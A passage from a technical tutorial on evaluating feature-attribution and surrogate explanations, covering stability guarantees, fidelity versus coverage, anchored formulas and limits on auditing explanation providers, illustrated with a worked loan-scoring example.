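λ = 2√d × L

where d is the number of features. If the model's limit holds for every pair, so does the limit on SHAP. If it holds only for most pairs, the guarantee needs an additional assumption, because SHAP also queries the model on inputs with some features removed, and the model could be much less smooth there. The researchers prove similar results for two other families of methods that remove features.

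The proof relies on SHAP's attributions being averages of differences between model outputs. If two inputs are close, replacing the same features in both with fixed values leaves them at least as close, so the corresponding outputs in each difference are close too.

The loan score has L = 2, which gives λ = 5.7. With (0.5, 0.5) as the reference point, the SHAP attributions are (0.325, 0.095) for the applicant at (0.71, 0.69) and (0.285, 0.115) for the one at (0.69, 0.71). The distance between the attributions is 1.6 times the distance between the applicants, well within the limit. The SHAP attributions change by 13% of their original length, while the exact slopes change by 71%.

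This contrast arises because the loan score changes continuously but its slopes jump. Limiting how fast a model's output changes is enough to stabilise methods built from outputs. Methods that report exact gradients also need a limit on how fast the slopes change, which the loan score doesn't have.

Khan and colleagues tested their theory by training the same neural network with a strong, a weak or no constraint on its Lipschitz constant. The more constrained networks had more astute explanations. Scale may account for part of this effect, because halving a model's output also halves its SHAP attributions and the distances between them, without making the explanations more consistent with one another.

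In another test, observed astuteness was always higher than the guarantee, sometimes by a wide margin. But the researchers set r to the median distance between training points, so half of all pairs counted as neighbours. The test therefore measured how explanations vary across much of the dataset rather than under slight changes to the input.

They also compared LIME with SHAP on four benchmark datasets. With a neural network, LIME had higher astuteness on all four, but with a logistic regression, SHAP had higher astuteness on three of the four. So it is hard to say which method is more stable in general.

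### Change relative to the model

A Lipschitz estimate counts every large change in an explanation as instability, even if the model treats the two inputs differently. In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) propose comparing the change in the explanation with the change in the model's behavior. They also use percentage changes in the attributions, which makes methods with different scales easier to compare.

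Three measures of stability are ratios with the same numerator, the norm of the vector of percentage changes in the attributions. *Relative input stability* divides this by the norm of the percentage changes in the input, *relative output stability* by the change in the model's raw score, and *relative representation stability* by the percentage changes in a hidden layer. Each measure takes the largest ratio over nearby inputs with the same predicted class, so higher values mean less stability, despite the names.

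From the applicant at (0.69, 0.71) to the one at (0.71, 0.69), the slope for x1 rises by 100% and the slope for x2 falls by 100%. Together these changes form a vector of length 1.41.

| Divided by the change in | Size of that change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| the inputs, as percentages | 0.040 | 35 |
| the score | 0.02 | 71 |
| the hidden units' sums, as percentages | 2 | 0.71 |

The first two ratios make the exact slopes look very unstable, while the third makes them look more stable than the network. The third does so because the second hidden unit's sum changes by 200%, from −0.02 to 0.02. This large change correctly reflects that the unit has switched on. But any sum close to zero produces large percentages, so the third ratio could also make an explanation look stable when it changes a lot and no unit has switched.

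Comparing scores doesn't reliably detect a change in the model's behaviour either. Applicants at (0.70, 0.72) and (0.71, 0.69) both score 0.42, but the model's slopes are (1, 1) at the first point and (2, 0) at the second. Because the change in score is zero, the method divides by a tiny constant instead, and the ratio becomes very large even though both explanations are correct.

Percentage changes in the attributions are also undefined when the starting value is zero, as happens with the applicant whose slopes are (2, 0). LIME's short explanations give most features a coefficient of exactly zero, so software that computes these measures has to handle this case, and the results may depend on how it does so.

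Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues compared six methods and a random baseline on data about credit, bail and income, using 100 test points per dataset and 50 altered copies of each point. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad was the most stable on the measures that involve the score and the hidden layer, ahead of the others by 12.7% on average. This fits the calculation above, in which averaging greatly reduced the change in the slopes, but the measures don't show how much fidelity SmoothGrad lost.

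### Certificates for a different kind of stability

Some papers guarantee stability in a different sense. In *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) use an attribution to select the most important features, for example the top 25% of an image's patches, and blank out the rest. They call this selection stable if the model's prediction stays the same when more patches are added back. In one of their examples, the model predicted "goldfish" from the selected patches alone, but adding a single patch changed the prediction to "axolotl".

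This property concerns the prediction, not the explanation, so an attribution method could select completely different patches for two nearly identical photographs and still satisfy it on both. The property is closer to the precision of an anchor.

To guarantee it, Xue and colleagues replace the model with a smoothed version. This version keeps each feature with probability λ, blanks out the others and averages the original model's outputs over many such copies. Adding one feature can then change any class probability by at most λ, because the feature is blanked out in all but a share λ of the copies. If the two most likely classes have probabilities p1 and p2 when the model sees only the selected features, the prediction must survive adding up to

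(p1 − p2) / (2λ)

features. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 and λ = 1/4, this is 1.4, so the certificate covers one extra patch. A smaller λ extends the guarantee, but the model then sees less of each image and becomes less accurate. The certificate also applies only to the smoothed model. In tests on a smaller set of images, attacks often failed to change the prediction until they had altered up to half of the features, so the guarantees are probably much weaker than the real stability.

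Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, avoid the smoothed model by accepting a statistical guarantee. They define the stability rate as the probability that the prediction stays the same after a random addition of up to r features, and estimate it by sampling. To get within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ, they need

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

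samples, which is 738 if both ε and δ are 0.05. This number doesn't depend on the size of the model or the image.

An explanation can have a high stability rate even when adding one particular feature always changes the prediction. In the image experiments, each image had 196 patches and the explanation used 49 of them. Suppose adding one particular patch from the other 147 always changes the prediction. A random addition of up to three patches includes that patch only about 2% of the time, so the stability rate can still be about 98%.

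Jin and colleagues can also certify what they call hard stability, meaning that no addition of up to r features changes the prediction. If 59 random additions all leave the prediction unchanged, we can be 95% confident that at most 5% of additions would change it, though some still may. This is the same calculation as for the 59 matches for an anchor.

On image models, LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than the gradient-based methods. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola reported the reverse, but the results don't conflict, because stability rates are measured by adding features to an explanation, while Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola changed the input.

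### Should an explanation be stable where the model is not?

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give two reasons to want similar explanations for similar inputs. First, an explanation that is valid around a point should stay roughly the same near that point. Second, anyone who uses a simple formula in place of the model needs it to work for nearby inputs. Khan and colleagues add the example of a doctor, who would expect the same factors to matter for two patients with the same symptoms and diagnosis.

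Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues reply that an explanation is supposed to represent the model, so it should change when the model's behaviour changes. Their example is a small network that classifies points from two classes arranged in circles. Some slightly altered inputs kept their predicted class, but their hidden representations resembled those of the other class. They argue that a measure based only on the inputs would wrongly require the same explanation for all of them.

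Stability alone does not make an explanation reliable. A method that gave every applicant the slopes (1, 1) would have a Lipschitz estimate of 0, but most of its explanations would be wrong. Khan and colleagues accept that stability can conflict with correctness and treat stability as only one part of reliability.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that whether an explanation should be stable when the model isn't depends on the explanation's purpose. They imagine an image classifier that relies on both the object and background noise, with different noise mattering in different images. An engineer looking for faults needs an explanation that includes the noise. Someone who wants to learn about the objects as well as the model needs an explanation that shows what the model uses consistently, and that explanation may have to be more stable than the model itself.

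For the second purpose, leaving out the unstable part is risky because it makes the model look more stable than it is. A person contesting a decision may have been refused because of the part left out.

The size of the change the reader has in mind also matters. The exact slopes of our two applicants are completely different, but their practical options are similar. To reach a score of 0.5, the applicant at (0.71, 0.69) has to raise x1 by 0.04 or x2 by 0.1, and the one at (0.69, 0.71) has to raise x1 by 0.06 or x2 by 0.1. The exact explanation for the first applicant is that x2 has no effect. This is true only until her x2 reaches 0.71, and it would lead her to overlook a change that would get her the loan. For changes of this size, the averaged slopes are better for her because they correctly show that both features can help and that x1 helps more.

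A sudden jump in the score calls for the opposite choice. Suppose the lender adds 0.1 to the score of everyone with an x1 of at least 0.7. The applicant at (0.71, 0.69) then scores 0.52 and gets the loan, while the second applicant, at (0.69, 0.71), still scores 0.40. If the second applicant raised her x1 by 0.01, her score would rise to 0.51 and she would get the loan. A linear fit to normally distributed samples of width 0.1 spreads the jump over the whole neighbourhood, so it predicts that this change would raise her score by only 0.018. To see how close she is to approval, she needs an explanation that changes abruptly at 0.7.

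## How far from its instance an explanation holds

The loan score is exactly 2x1 − 1 for a quarter of all applicants, including the one at (0.8, 0.6), but a reader who sees only the formula may apply it to anyone. To know how far to trust the formula, the reader needs its error over a stated group of applicants and its coverage, the share of all applicants in that group. The table gives both for four groups, assuming applicants are spread evenly over the unit square. Each error is the square root of the mean squared error (RMSE), so it is on the same scale as the score.

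| Group | Coverage | Error of 2x1 − 1 | Error of the best linear formula for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 > x2 and x1 + x2 > 1 | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| x1 at least 0.5 | 50% | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| x1 > x2 | 50% | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| everyone | 100% | 0.46 | 0.12 |

The two middle groups each contain half of all applicants, but the formula's error is twice as large in one as in the other. So saying that an explanation holds for half the population means little without saying which half. Over the whole square, the formula is never too high, and its error is largest for applicants with x1 = 0, who score 0 while the formula gives −1.

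### Right decisions from a wrong score

The lender approves scores of at least 0.5, and the formula 2x1 − 1 reaches 0.5 at x1 = 0.75. If we use the formula to predict decisions instead of scores, it is right for 93.75% of all applicants. The best linear fit to the whole square, x1 − 1/6, has about a quarter of the formula's error on the score, but it is right for only 92.4% of decisions.

A formula can predict decisions well and still describe the score poorly, because a decision depends only on which side of 0.5 the score is on. Any formula that rises through 0.5 at x1 = 0.75 predicts the same decisions. For example, 100x1 − 74.5 is also right for 93.75% of applicants, although it implies that raising x1 by 0.01 would add a whole point to the score. An applicant therefore can't use the 93.75% to judge how much a change would help her.

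The percentage also depends on how common each decision is. Predicting that the lender refuses everyone would be right for 69% of applicants. All the errors of 2x1 − 1 are on applicants the lender approves, and it gets a fifth of those applicants wrong.

### Complexity, fidelity and coverage

When a surrogate fits badly over a wide region, its user can make it more complex or choose a smaller region. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, treat complexity, fidelity and coverage as quantities to trade off against one another. A user might fix the region and the number of features and look for the best fit, or fix the fidelity and see how much complexity each region requires.

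In the loan example, a single test, whether x1 is at least 0.75, is right for 93.75% of all applicants. It is always right for the half of applicants with an x2 between 0.25 and 0.75. A longer rule also approves applicants with an x1 of at least 0.583 if their x2 is at least 0.833 or at most 0.167. It is right for 97.9% of all applicants, but it has four cut-offs instead of one.

Poyiadzi and colleagues ran similar comparisons on small datasets. They drew 2,000 points evenly from a ball around the instance, fitted a surrogate to the model's predictions and repeated this for many radii. For a neural network trained on data shaped like two crescents, a linear surrogate became more accurate as the ball shrank, until its accuracy and coefficients stabilized. The first feature's coefficient was positive in the largest ball and negative in the smaller ones. For data arranged in circles, decision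 trees of unlimited depth fitted well at every radius and became simpler as the ball shrank.

They recommend showing users a range of radii instead of one. To separate real changes from sampling noise, they fitted 500 surrogates at each radius, each to a fresh sample of 200 points. This seems a good way to report a local explanation, because if a coefficient changes sign between two radii and the change is much larger than the spread of those fits, the reader knows not to apply the smaller region's explanation to the larger one.

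However, a radius is a poor measure of coverage. The formula 2x1 − 1 is exact for 25% of applicants, but the largest circle around the applicant at (0.8, 0.6) in which it is exact contains only 6%, because the region where it holds is a triangle and she is close to one of its sides. With real data, a ball of a given radius may contain thousands of people or none.

Poyiadzi and colleagues also expect that a smaller region allows a better fit at the same complexity. This is usually true, but average accuracy can fall as the region shrinks. The applicant at (0.6, 0.95) is in a small square where x1 is between 0.5 and 0.75 and x2 is at least 0.75. The lender's boundary runs diagonally from corner to corner of that square, so the best single test on x1 or x2 is right for only 75% of the people in it. A linear formula using both features would be right for all of them.

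### Testing explanations built nearby

The usual fidelity test takes an instance, builds its explanation and checks it on points nearby. Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, reverse the roles. They take a real input x and ask how well explanations built at nearby points x′ predict the model's output at x. Their measure, *mirrored neighbourhood fidelity*, is the average of

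(f(x) − g_x′(x))²

where x comes from the data distribution, x′ comes from a neighbourhood of x, and g_x′ is the explanation built at x′. Despite the name, it measures error, so lower is better.

For the two near-identical applicants in the section on stability, the exact formula for the one at (0.69, 0.71) is x1 + x2 − 1. Applied to the one at (0.71, 0.69), it gives 0.40, while her true score is 0.42. The error is only 0.02, even though the two applicants' slopes are completely different, because the score doesn't jump between them. The same formula is badly wrong further past the line x1 = x2. It gives 0.4 for the applicant at (0.9, 0.5), whose true score is 0.8.

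The mirrored measure's main advantage is that it always tests explanations on real inputs. Li and colleagues illustrate this with the model f = x1 − βx1x2², where every real input has x2 = 0, so the model equals x1 on real inputs. Fitting a linear formula around the origin to normally distributed samples, with a standard deviation of 1 in both features, gives x1 a slope of 1 − β, which is −9 if β is 10. This is the best linear fit to the samples, but its slope has the wrong sign for every input that can occur. A fit that minimises the mirrored error uses only real data points, weighted by how close they are, and finds the correct slope of 1.

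This reliance on real data has drawbacks, which Li and colleagues describe. Suppose a third feature, x3, always equals x1 in the data. The formulas x1, x3 and 2x3 − x1 then all have a mirrored error of zero, even though the model doesn't use x3. Samples in which x3 differs from x1 would reveal this.

Rare cases can also get explanations that mostly describe common ones. A patient with an unusual disease, for example, might receive a formula fitted largely to healthy people. If the weights follow a normal curve centred on the instance, a point two standard deviations away has 0.135 times the weight of a point at the instance. If cases near that distant point are 100 times as common as cases near the instance, together they count 13.5 times as much in the fit.

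### What the bounds say about unseen data

LIME can always reduce its sampling error by generating more samples. MAPLE and similar methods reuse one set of real data for every explanation, so in a small neighbourhood they may fit a formula to only a few points. Such a formula can match those points closely but be inaccurate for another person.

Li and colleagues prove a limit on this kind of overfitting. With high probability, the mirrored error on unseen data is at most the mirrored error on the m data points used to build the explanations, plus a term proportional to

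ρ × R × ln m

R measures how easily the simple formulas could fit random labels, and it typically shrinks as 1/√m. The factor ρ measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap. It is 1 if they are all the same and √m if no two overlap. If no two overlap, the added term doesn't shrink as the data grow, and the bound is useless.

They also work out ρ for a simplified case in which every neighbourhood is uniform and covers the same share c of the data. In that case ρ = 1/√c, so apart from the logarithm, the added term shrinks as 1/√(cm). Since cm is the number of data points in each neighbourhood, this matches the intuition that an explanation built on 100 people should be more dependable than one built on four. With 10,000 data points, neighbourhoods covering 1% of the data contain 100 points each, and ρ is 10.

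The bound assumes that the model and the neighbourhoods were fixed before anyone looked at these data, and that outputs stay within a known range. It applies to the average over all inputs, so it guarantees nothing about any one person's explanation. MAPLE doesn't minimise the mirrored error, so the result applies to it only indirectly. The logarithm and the constants make the bound loose, so it is more useful for showing how the gap changes with neighbourhood width than for calculating the size of the gap.

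Li and colleagues explained neural networks on several standard regression datasets, using half of the test data to produce the explanations and the other half to evaluate them. As the neighbourhoods widened, the error on the first half rose steadily, but the gap between the errors on the two halves shrank on most datasets. Over some range of widths the error on the second half fell, so the narrowest neighbourhood wasn't the best, even for predicting the model's outputs near the instance.

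They also found widths at which ρ grew only as about m^0.2 while the mirrored error stayed low. At that rate, ten times as much data would roughly halve the added term, ignoring the logarithm. They warn that with many features, as in images, practical neighbourhoods may hardly overlap, in which case the bound guarantees nothing.

A second theorem limits the model's own squared error on unseen data to at most the sum of four times its squared error on the training data, four times the mirrored error on the training data, twice the mirrored error on unseen data, and a similar extra term. If the squared training error and both mirrored errors were 0.01, the limit would be 0.1 before adding the extra term. Li and colleagues conclude that a model that is easy to explain locally has better guarantees on new data. The theorem gives only an upper limit, so a model that is hard to explain may still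 predict well.

### Training a model to be easier to explain

The methods so far explain a model without changing it. Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, instead train the model to be easier to explain. Their method, ExpO, adds a penalty to the usual training objective, and the penalty's weight sets the balance between accuracy and ease of explanation.

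When features have a clear meaning, ExpO draws points around each training input, fits a linear formula to the model's outputs at those points, and penalises the mean squared error of that fit. For images, where a change to one pixel means little to a person, it penalises the mean squared difference between the model's output at the input and its outputs at the points around it.

The penalty for images discourages steep slopes, whether or not a simple formula could describe them, so it can be large where the first penalty is 0. With points spread evenly over a circle of radius 0.1, the first penalty is 0 at (0.8, 0.6), where the loan score is exactly linear, and 0.00035 at (0.7, 0.7), where the score bends. The penalty for images is 0.01 at the first point and 0.0075 at the second, so it is larger where a linear explanation is perfect.

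Plumb and colleagues report that ExpO improved the fidelity of explanations by at least 25% on seven regression datasets and a medical classification task, and made predictions slightly more accurate. On digit images, it improved stability by orders of magnitude. Fidelity also improved for MAPLE's explanations, even though MAPLE learns its own neighbourhoods from the data instead of using the ones from ExpO's training. Li and colleagues found that ExpO also lowered the mirrored error on all of their datasets.

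The computation needed to fit a linear formula at every training input grows with the cube of the number of features. A faster version changes one randomly chosen feature at a time.

A longer version of *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2019) adds a user study. Most participants who preferred the model trained with ExpO said its output changed as the explanation had led them to expect. Most of those who preferred the ordinary model cared more about how quickly they could reach the task's goal. Only someone who trains the model can use ExpO, so it can't help someone who has to explain an existing model.

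### Formulas that must match the prediction

LIME's surrogate gave the loan applicant a score of 0.611 instead of 0.6. Koriche and colleagues rule out such mismatches. They code every input as a list of conditions, with +1 for each condition that holds and −1 for each that doesn't, and scale the model's output to between −1 and 1. An explanation w is a linear formula with at most k non-zero coefficients, including the constant, that must satisfy w · x = f(x). They call this requirement *anchoring*, though it is unrelated to the if-then rules of Anchors.

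In the paper's example, a customer has a loan rate of 8%. Her low debt contributes −3 percentage points and her short credit history +11. She could not have learned from a list of the two conditions that they work in opposite directions.

They judge a formula by two kinds of error, each an average over samples z from a neighbourhood of x:

- *Fidelity error* is the average of ¼(w · z − f(z))² over all samples.
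- *Relevance error* is the average of ¼(f(z) − f(x))² over the samples to which the formula gives the same value as x, so that w · z = w · x.

For a classifier that outputs −1 or 1, relevance error is the share of samples, among those with the same surrogate total as the instance, that get a different decision from it. If every combination of the chosen conditions gives a different total, the samples with the same total are those that match the instance on every chosen condition. Relevance error is then one minus the precision of the rule that requires this match, and the coefficients don't affect it.

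We can calculate both errors for the loan applicant from the four variants in the section on LIME, with the same weights. Let s1 and s2 be +1 if the corresponding feature keeps its value and −1 if 0.5 replaces it. Both formulas below give 0.6 at the instance, as anchoring requires.

| Formula | Fidelity error | Relevance error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.333 + 0.267 s1 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| 0.5 + 0.1 s2 | 0.0206 | 0.0208 |

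The first formula has no relevance error because both variants that keep x1 score 0.6. The second has a large error because the variants that keep x2 score 0.6 and 0.1.

### From fidelity to relevance

Like the search for short probabilistic rules, finding the formula with the lowest relevance error is extremely hard for a neural network. Koriche and colleagues therefore minimise fidelity error, which is easy to estimate from samples, and prove that for an anchored formula

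relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k × fidelity error

Each of their samples keeps each condition of the instance with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)), independently of the others. A larger σ therefore means a smaller neighbourhood, which is the opposite of how LIME's kernel width works.

A sample matches the instance on all k chosen conditions with probability at least 1/(1 + e^(−σ))^k, and every such sample has w · z = w · x. The formula gives exactly f(x) for all samples with w · z = w · x, so the average fidelity error in this group is the relevance error. The other samples can't have negative errors, so the overall fidelity error is at least the relevance error times the group's share of the samples. Without anchoring, the formula wouldn't give f(x) in this group and the argument would fail.

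For k = 5, the factor is 4.8 at σ = 1, 1.9 at σ = 2 and 1.3 at σ = 3. If the fidelity error is 0.02, the relevance error is therefore at most 0.096 at σ = 1 and 0.026 at σ = 3. A low relevance error doesn't guarantee a low fidelity error, because the formula may still fit badly on inputs that don't match the instance.

The paper gives two algorithms. One passes the problem to a mixed-integer solver, which can prove that it has found the best set of k coefficients for the samples. The other, iterative hard thresholding, starts with the whole prediction in the constant term. In each iteration, it adjusts the coefficients to reduce the error, then moves to the closest formula that has at most k non-zero coefficients and matches the prediction.

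Both methods have guarantees, but they are too weak to serve as numerical estimates. For the solver with k = 5 and 100 conditions, estimating fidelity error to within 0.1 takes about 2.9 million samples in theory, but the main experiments used 5,000. For iterative hard thresholding with k = 5 and σ = 1, the relevance error could be about 2,500 times the best fidelity error on the samples.

The faster algorithm, iterative hard thresholding, did almost as well as the solver. Koriche and colleagues explained ten predictions of a neural network on each of 16 datasets, with k = 5 and σ = 1. The two algorithms' fidelity errors agreed to three decimal places on 12 datasets and differed by at most 6% on the other four. Iterative hard thresholding took at most 0.14 seconds on a graphics processor. Within a two-minute limit, the solver proved its answer optimal for every prediction with up to 69 conditions,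 but for only 2 of the 60 predictions with 149 or more.

### What anchoring costs

The table gives average fidelity errors for four of the datasets.

| Dataset | Solver | Hard thresholding | LIME | MAPLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.104 | 0.105 | 0.094 | 0.199 |
| Adult income | 0.152 | 0.152 | 0.144 | 0.269 |
| California housing | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.027 |
| Cancer drug response | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.009 | 0.008 |

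LIME also used five coefficients, and its fidelity error was often lower, but it did not match the model's prediction at the instance in any of the 160 cases. The average gap ranged from 0.026 to 0.783 across the datasets, and the gap was above 1 in 7 of the 80 classification cases. A gap above 1 is serious because the classes are −1 and 1, so the surrogate can fall on the wrong side of zero and predict the wrong class. Koriche and colleagues describe a gap of 1 as the distance between the two classes, but that distance is 2.

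MAPLE missed the prediction in 84% of cases. Its error was low on the cancer drug data, but it has no limit on the number of coefficients and used about 600 on average there, so this result is weak evidence about the accuracy of short explanations.

LIME's advantage over the solver increases with the size of LIME's gap (correlation 0.92). Koriche and colleagues call this advantage an artefact of ignoring the anchoring condition. It can also be read as a drawback of anchoring, because forcing a short formula through one point makes it fit worse elsewhere. On the cancer drug data, anchoring doubled the fidelity error. Someone who wants to predict how the model treats similar inputs may reasonably prefer LIME's formula, but someone who has to justify one decision needs a formula that doesn't contradict it.

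They report that both of their algorithms consistently had lower relevance error than LIME when they varied k, σ and the number of samples. This is evidence that their algorithms chose better conditions, but it doesn't show that their coefficients were more accurate, because relevance error usually depends only on which conditions a formula includes.

All these errors were also measured on many inputs that can't exist. The experiments divided each numerical feature into four ranges and coded each range as a separate condition. Because the sampling changes conditions independently, a house can end up in two age ranges at once, or in none. At σ = 1, a given feature falls in exactly one range in about 40% of samples. The California data have eight such features, so only about one sample in 1,500 describes a possible house.

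### Accurate on average, wrong for matching inputs

Suppose a bank refuses a loan and explains the decision with an anchored formula that has five coefficients, each on a condition the applicant can check. The fidelity error is 0.05 at σ = 1, which looks small. A reader will naturally apply the formula to other people who match the applicant on all five conditions, but only 21% of the samples do. If most of the error fell on those samples, the formula could be accurate on average and still fail for the people it appears to describe. The bound allows a relevance error of up to 0.24, so almost a quarter of the people who match her could get the loan.

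The bound was even weaker for the classifiers in the experiments. On the adult income data, the average fidelity error of 0.152 guarantees only that the relevance error is below 0.73. The true relevance error may be far lower, but the fidelity error is not enough to establish that.

Instead of relying on the bound, the bank can fix the five conditions, sample the others and calculate the share of decisions that differ from the applicant's. As with stability rates, 738 samples are enough to estimate this share to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If the bank samples the other conditions from real applicants who match on the five, the estimate also excludes people who couldn't exist.

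## What can be learned or checked from single explanations

A bank can test its explanations by running its model on as many made-up applicants as it likes, but an applicant usually has only her own file, the decision and the explanation. At best, she can pool these with what other applicants received. She may also have reason to be suspicious, because the bank controls both the model and the method that explains it, and would prefer explanations that make its decisions look fair.

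### Same explanation, same decision

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, propose two measures for classifiers that can be estimated from such pooled records. *Consistency* is the probability that another input with the same explanation gets the same prediction. *Sufficiency* is the probability that another input to which the explanation applies gets the same prediction. Suppose an image classifier labels a landscape "savannah" because, according to the explanation, it contains a zebra. Consistency is measured over the other images with that explanation, and sufficiency over all other images containing a zebra, including any whose own explanation is a baobab tree.

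For anchors, sufficiency is the same as precision. In one test, Dasgupta and colleagues used Anchors to explain why a model predicted that a 38-year-old man who worked in farming or fishing earned at most $50,000. With a precision threshold of 0.5, Anchors gave 2,364 test records the same rule as his, all with the same prediction, so the consistency was 1. But the rule's conditions fitted 7,438 records, 389 of which had the opposite prediction, so the sufficiency was 0.95. Anchors looks for conditions that favour the instance's own prediction, which is probably why those 389 received other rules. With a threshold of 0.95, the rule had more conditions, fitted only 1,690 records and had a sufficiency of 0.98.

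Sufficiency is the more useful measure for someone who reads a rule, because they will apply the rule to everyone it fits. Measuring sufficiency requires knowing whether an explanation applies to another input, and a list of LIME weights or SHAP attributions doesn't specify this. *DISCRET* (2024), a paper on explaining treatment effect estimates, therefore reports sufficiency only for methods that can produce rules.

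Consistency measures whether someone could work out the decision from the explanation alone, without seeing the applicant's file. It is defined for any method, but it can be high for a poor explanation and low for an exact one. SHAP has perfect consistency because its attributions add up to the gap between the prediction and a fixed base value, so two inputs with identical attributions must have the same score. A method that always assigned the whole gap to x1 would be just as consistent. The formula 2x1 − 1 is exact for every applicant in the right triangle of the unit square, and the lender approves three quarters of them. Its consistency is therefore 0.75 for an approved applicant and 0.25 for a refused one, even though it gives both the correct score.

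### Explanations that never repeat

To estimate consistency from a sample, Dasgupta and colleagues compare each input with the others that have the same explanation and record the share with the same prediction. If no other input has the same explanation, they record 0. Rare explanations therefore lower the estimate even when they are perfectly consistent.

In one experiment, a decision tree with 2,048 endpoints served as both the model and its own explanation, so the true consistency was 1. It took 4,300 records for the estimate to reach 0.9. If every endpoint were equally common, a given record would have a 12% chance of sharing its endpoint with none of the other 4,299, so the expected estimate would be 0.88.

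SHAP attributions hardly ever repeat exactly. On census data, SHAP's estimated consistency was 0.02, although the true value is 1. Keeping only the sign of each attribution raised the estimate to 0.68. One form of rounding raised it to 0.95 on the census data but left it at 0 on a chess dataset. Rounding also changes what the test measures, because two applicants with the same rounded attributions can have different scores.

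If every input has its own explanation, no estimator can reliably measure consistency or sufficiency from a finite sample. Dasgupta and colleagues prove this by constructing two explanation methods that give identical explanations on any finite sample, although consistency and sufficiency are both 1 for one method and 0.5 for the other. This kind of check therefore doesn't work on a company that words its reasons differently for every applicant.

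The scores also depend on the population. When the researchers split the census records into two groups with different shares of high earners, Anchors was the most consistent of four methods in one group and SHAP in the other.

### Auditing a provider from outside

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg study an audit that works even if no explanation repeats, as long as each one comes with a region. The auditor receives n inputs drawn at random from the population and, for each input x, the model's prediction and the explanation (R_x, g_x). The auditor can't query the model about anything else.

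The auditor has to estimate the *explainability loss*, the share of all inputs whose local loss is at least γ, a limit the auditor chooses. The local loss of an input x is the error rate of g_x within R_x. Averaging the local losses would give less information, because an average of 5% could mean that every explanation is wrong for 5% of its region, or that one explanation in twenty is wrong for its entire region. With γ = 0.1, the explainability loss is 0 in the first case and 0.05 in the second.

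The researchers' own auditing method splits the n inputs into two groups. For each input in one group, it finds the members of the other group that lie in the input's region and counts how many contradict the explanation. If every explanation has a coverage of at least λ, the number of inputs this requires is, apart from logarithms, proportional to

1/ε2² + 1/(λγ²ε1²)

Here ε2 is the permitted error in the estimated share, and ε1 sets how far a local loss can be from the limit γ and still count as either within or over it. With γ = 0.1 and ε1 = 0.5, this applies to losses between 0.05 and 0.15. If ε2 and the permitted chance of failure are both 0.05, the method needs about 2,230 test inputs inside each region. Each exact formula of the loan score covers a quarter of applicants, so a test group of about 9,000 would provide enough inputs.

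Suppose a model has 20 independent features, each spread evenly over its range, and each explanation covers a box that spans half the range of every feature. The box contains only (1/2)^20 of the population, or one input in 1,048,576. Finding 2,230 test inputs inside it would take a test group of about 2.3 billion. An auditor with 100,000 applicants' files would probably find nobody else in the box around a given applicant.

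### Why pooling the boxes doesn't help

An auditor might hope to manage with one or two inputs per box by combining the evidence from many boxes. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that this can't work in general. For any auditing method and almost any population, there is a model with explanations of coverage λ for which the method fails at least a third of the time if n is no more than

c0 / (ε × λ^(1 − c1ε))

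where ε is the larger of ε1 and ε2, and c0 and c1 are constants. The explanations can be as simple as a box with a constant answer. For small ε, this limit grows almost in proportion to 1/λ, as the number of inputs in the upper bound does.

A simplified case shows why. One provider's explanations are wrong for 10% of the inputs in every box, while another's are wrong for 20% of the inputs in half of the boxes and for none in the rest. With γ = 0.15, the explainability loss is 0 for the first provider and 0.5 for the second. But if no box contains more than one of the auditor's inputs, the auditor can't distinguish the two providers, because each input has a 10% chance of contradicting its explanation with either one. Two inputs in the same box would provide some evidence, since both would contradict the explanation 1% of the time for the first provider and 2% for the second.

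The proof constructs pairs of providers that are much harder to tell apart. With both tolerances at 0.01, the auditor learns nothing about which provider it faces until some box contains at least 24 inputs. Because the proof uses cautious constants, it rules out success for the million boxes above only with up to about 13,000 inputs. But five million inputs would also be too few, since the chance that any box would contain at least 24 of them is less than 1 in 1,000.

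The number of restricted features matters because the fractions covered on each feature multiply. A box that restricts all 20 features has to span 93% of each one to cover a quarter of the population. But the rule "x1 at least 0.75" covers a quarter of the loan applicants however many other features their files contain, so outsiders can realistically audit short rules.

Some methods imply that their explanation applies in a small ball around the instance, which restricts every feature. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example where the data lie on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, and the model puts the middle sphere in one class and the other two in another. For any linear explanation that applies to a ball around a point on the outer sphere, either the explanation is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the ball, or the ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of the data. With 20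 features, that limit is about one point in 1.2 billion.

The bounds also assume that the provider states each explanation's region, but LIME and gradient methods usually don't specify one. Even a successful audit shows only that the explanations match the model in their regions, and such explanations can still mislead. The researchers conclude that auditors need more access to the model. An auditor who can query it could generate test inputs inside a box instead of waiting for applicants to fall there. The 738 samples that were enough to estimate a stability rate would also be enough to estimate an explanation's error rate. Coverage would then matter much less, although the auditor would still need to know which inputs in the box are realistic.

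### What an explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues assume that the explanation has been computed exactly and ask what its recipient learns about the model. The recipient starts with a set of functions that the model could be, such as all decision trees of a certain depth. She keeps only the functions that give the observed prediction at x0, then rules out those that would have received a different explanation. An explanation that rules out at least one function is *non-trivial*. It is *informative* if the remaining set also has a lower Rademacher complexity.

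Rademacher complexity measures how well a set of functions can fit random labels. Suppose we draw n inputs at random and label each +1 or −1 by tossing a coin. For each function in the set, we multiply its output at every input by the label and average the results. The complexity is the expected value of the highest of these averages. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a set that can match every possible labelling has a complexity of 1. A set with only one function has a complexity of 0, because each label is equally likely to be +1 or −1 and so the function's expected average is 0.

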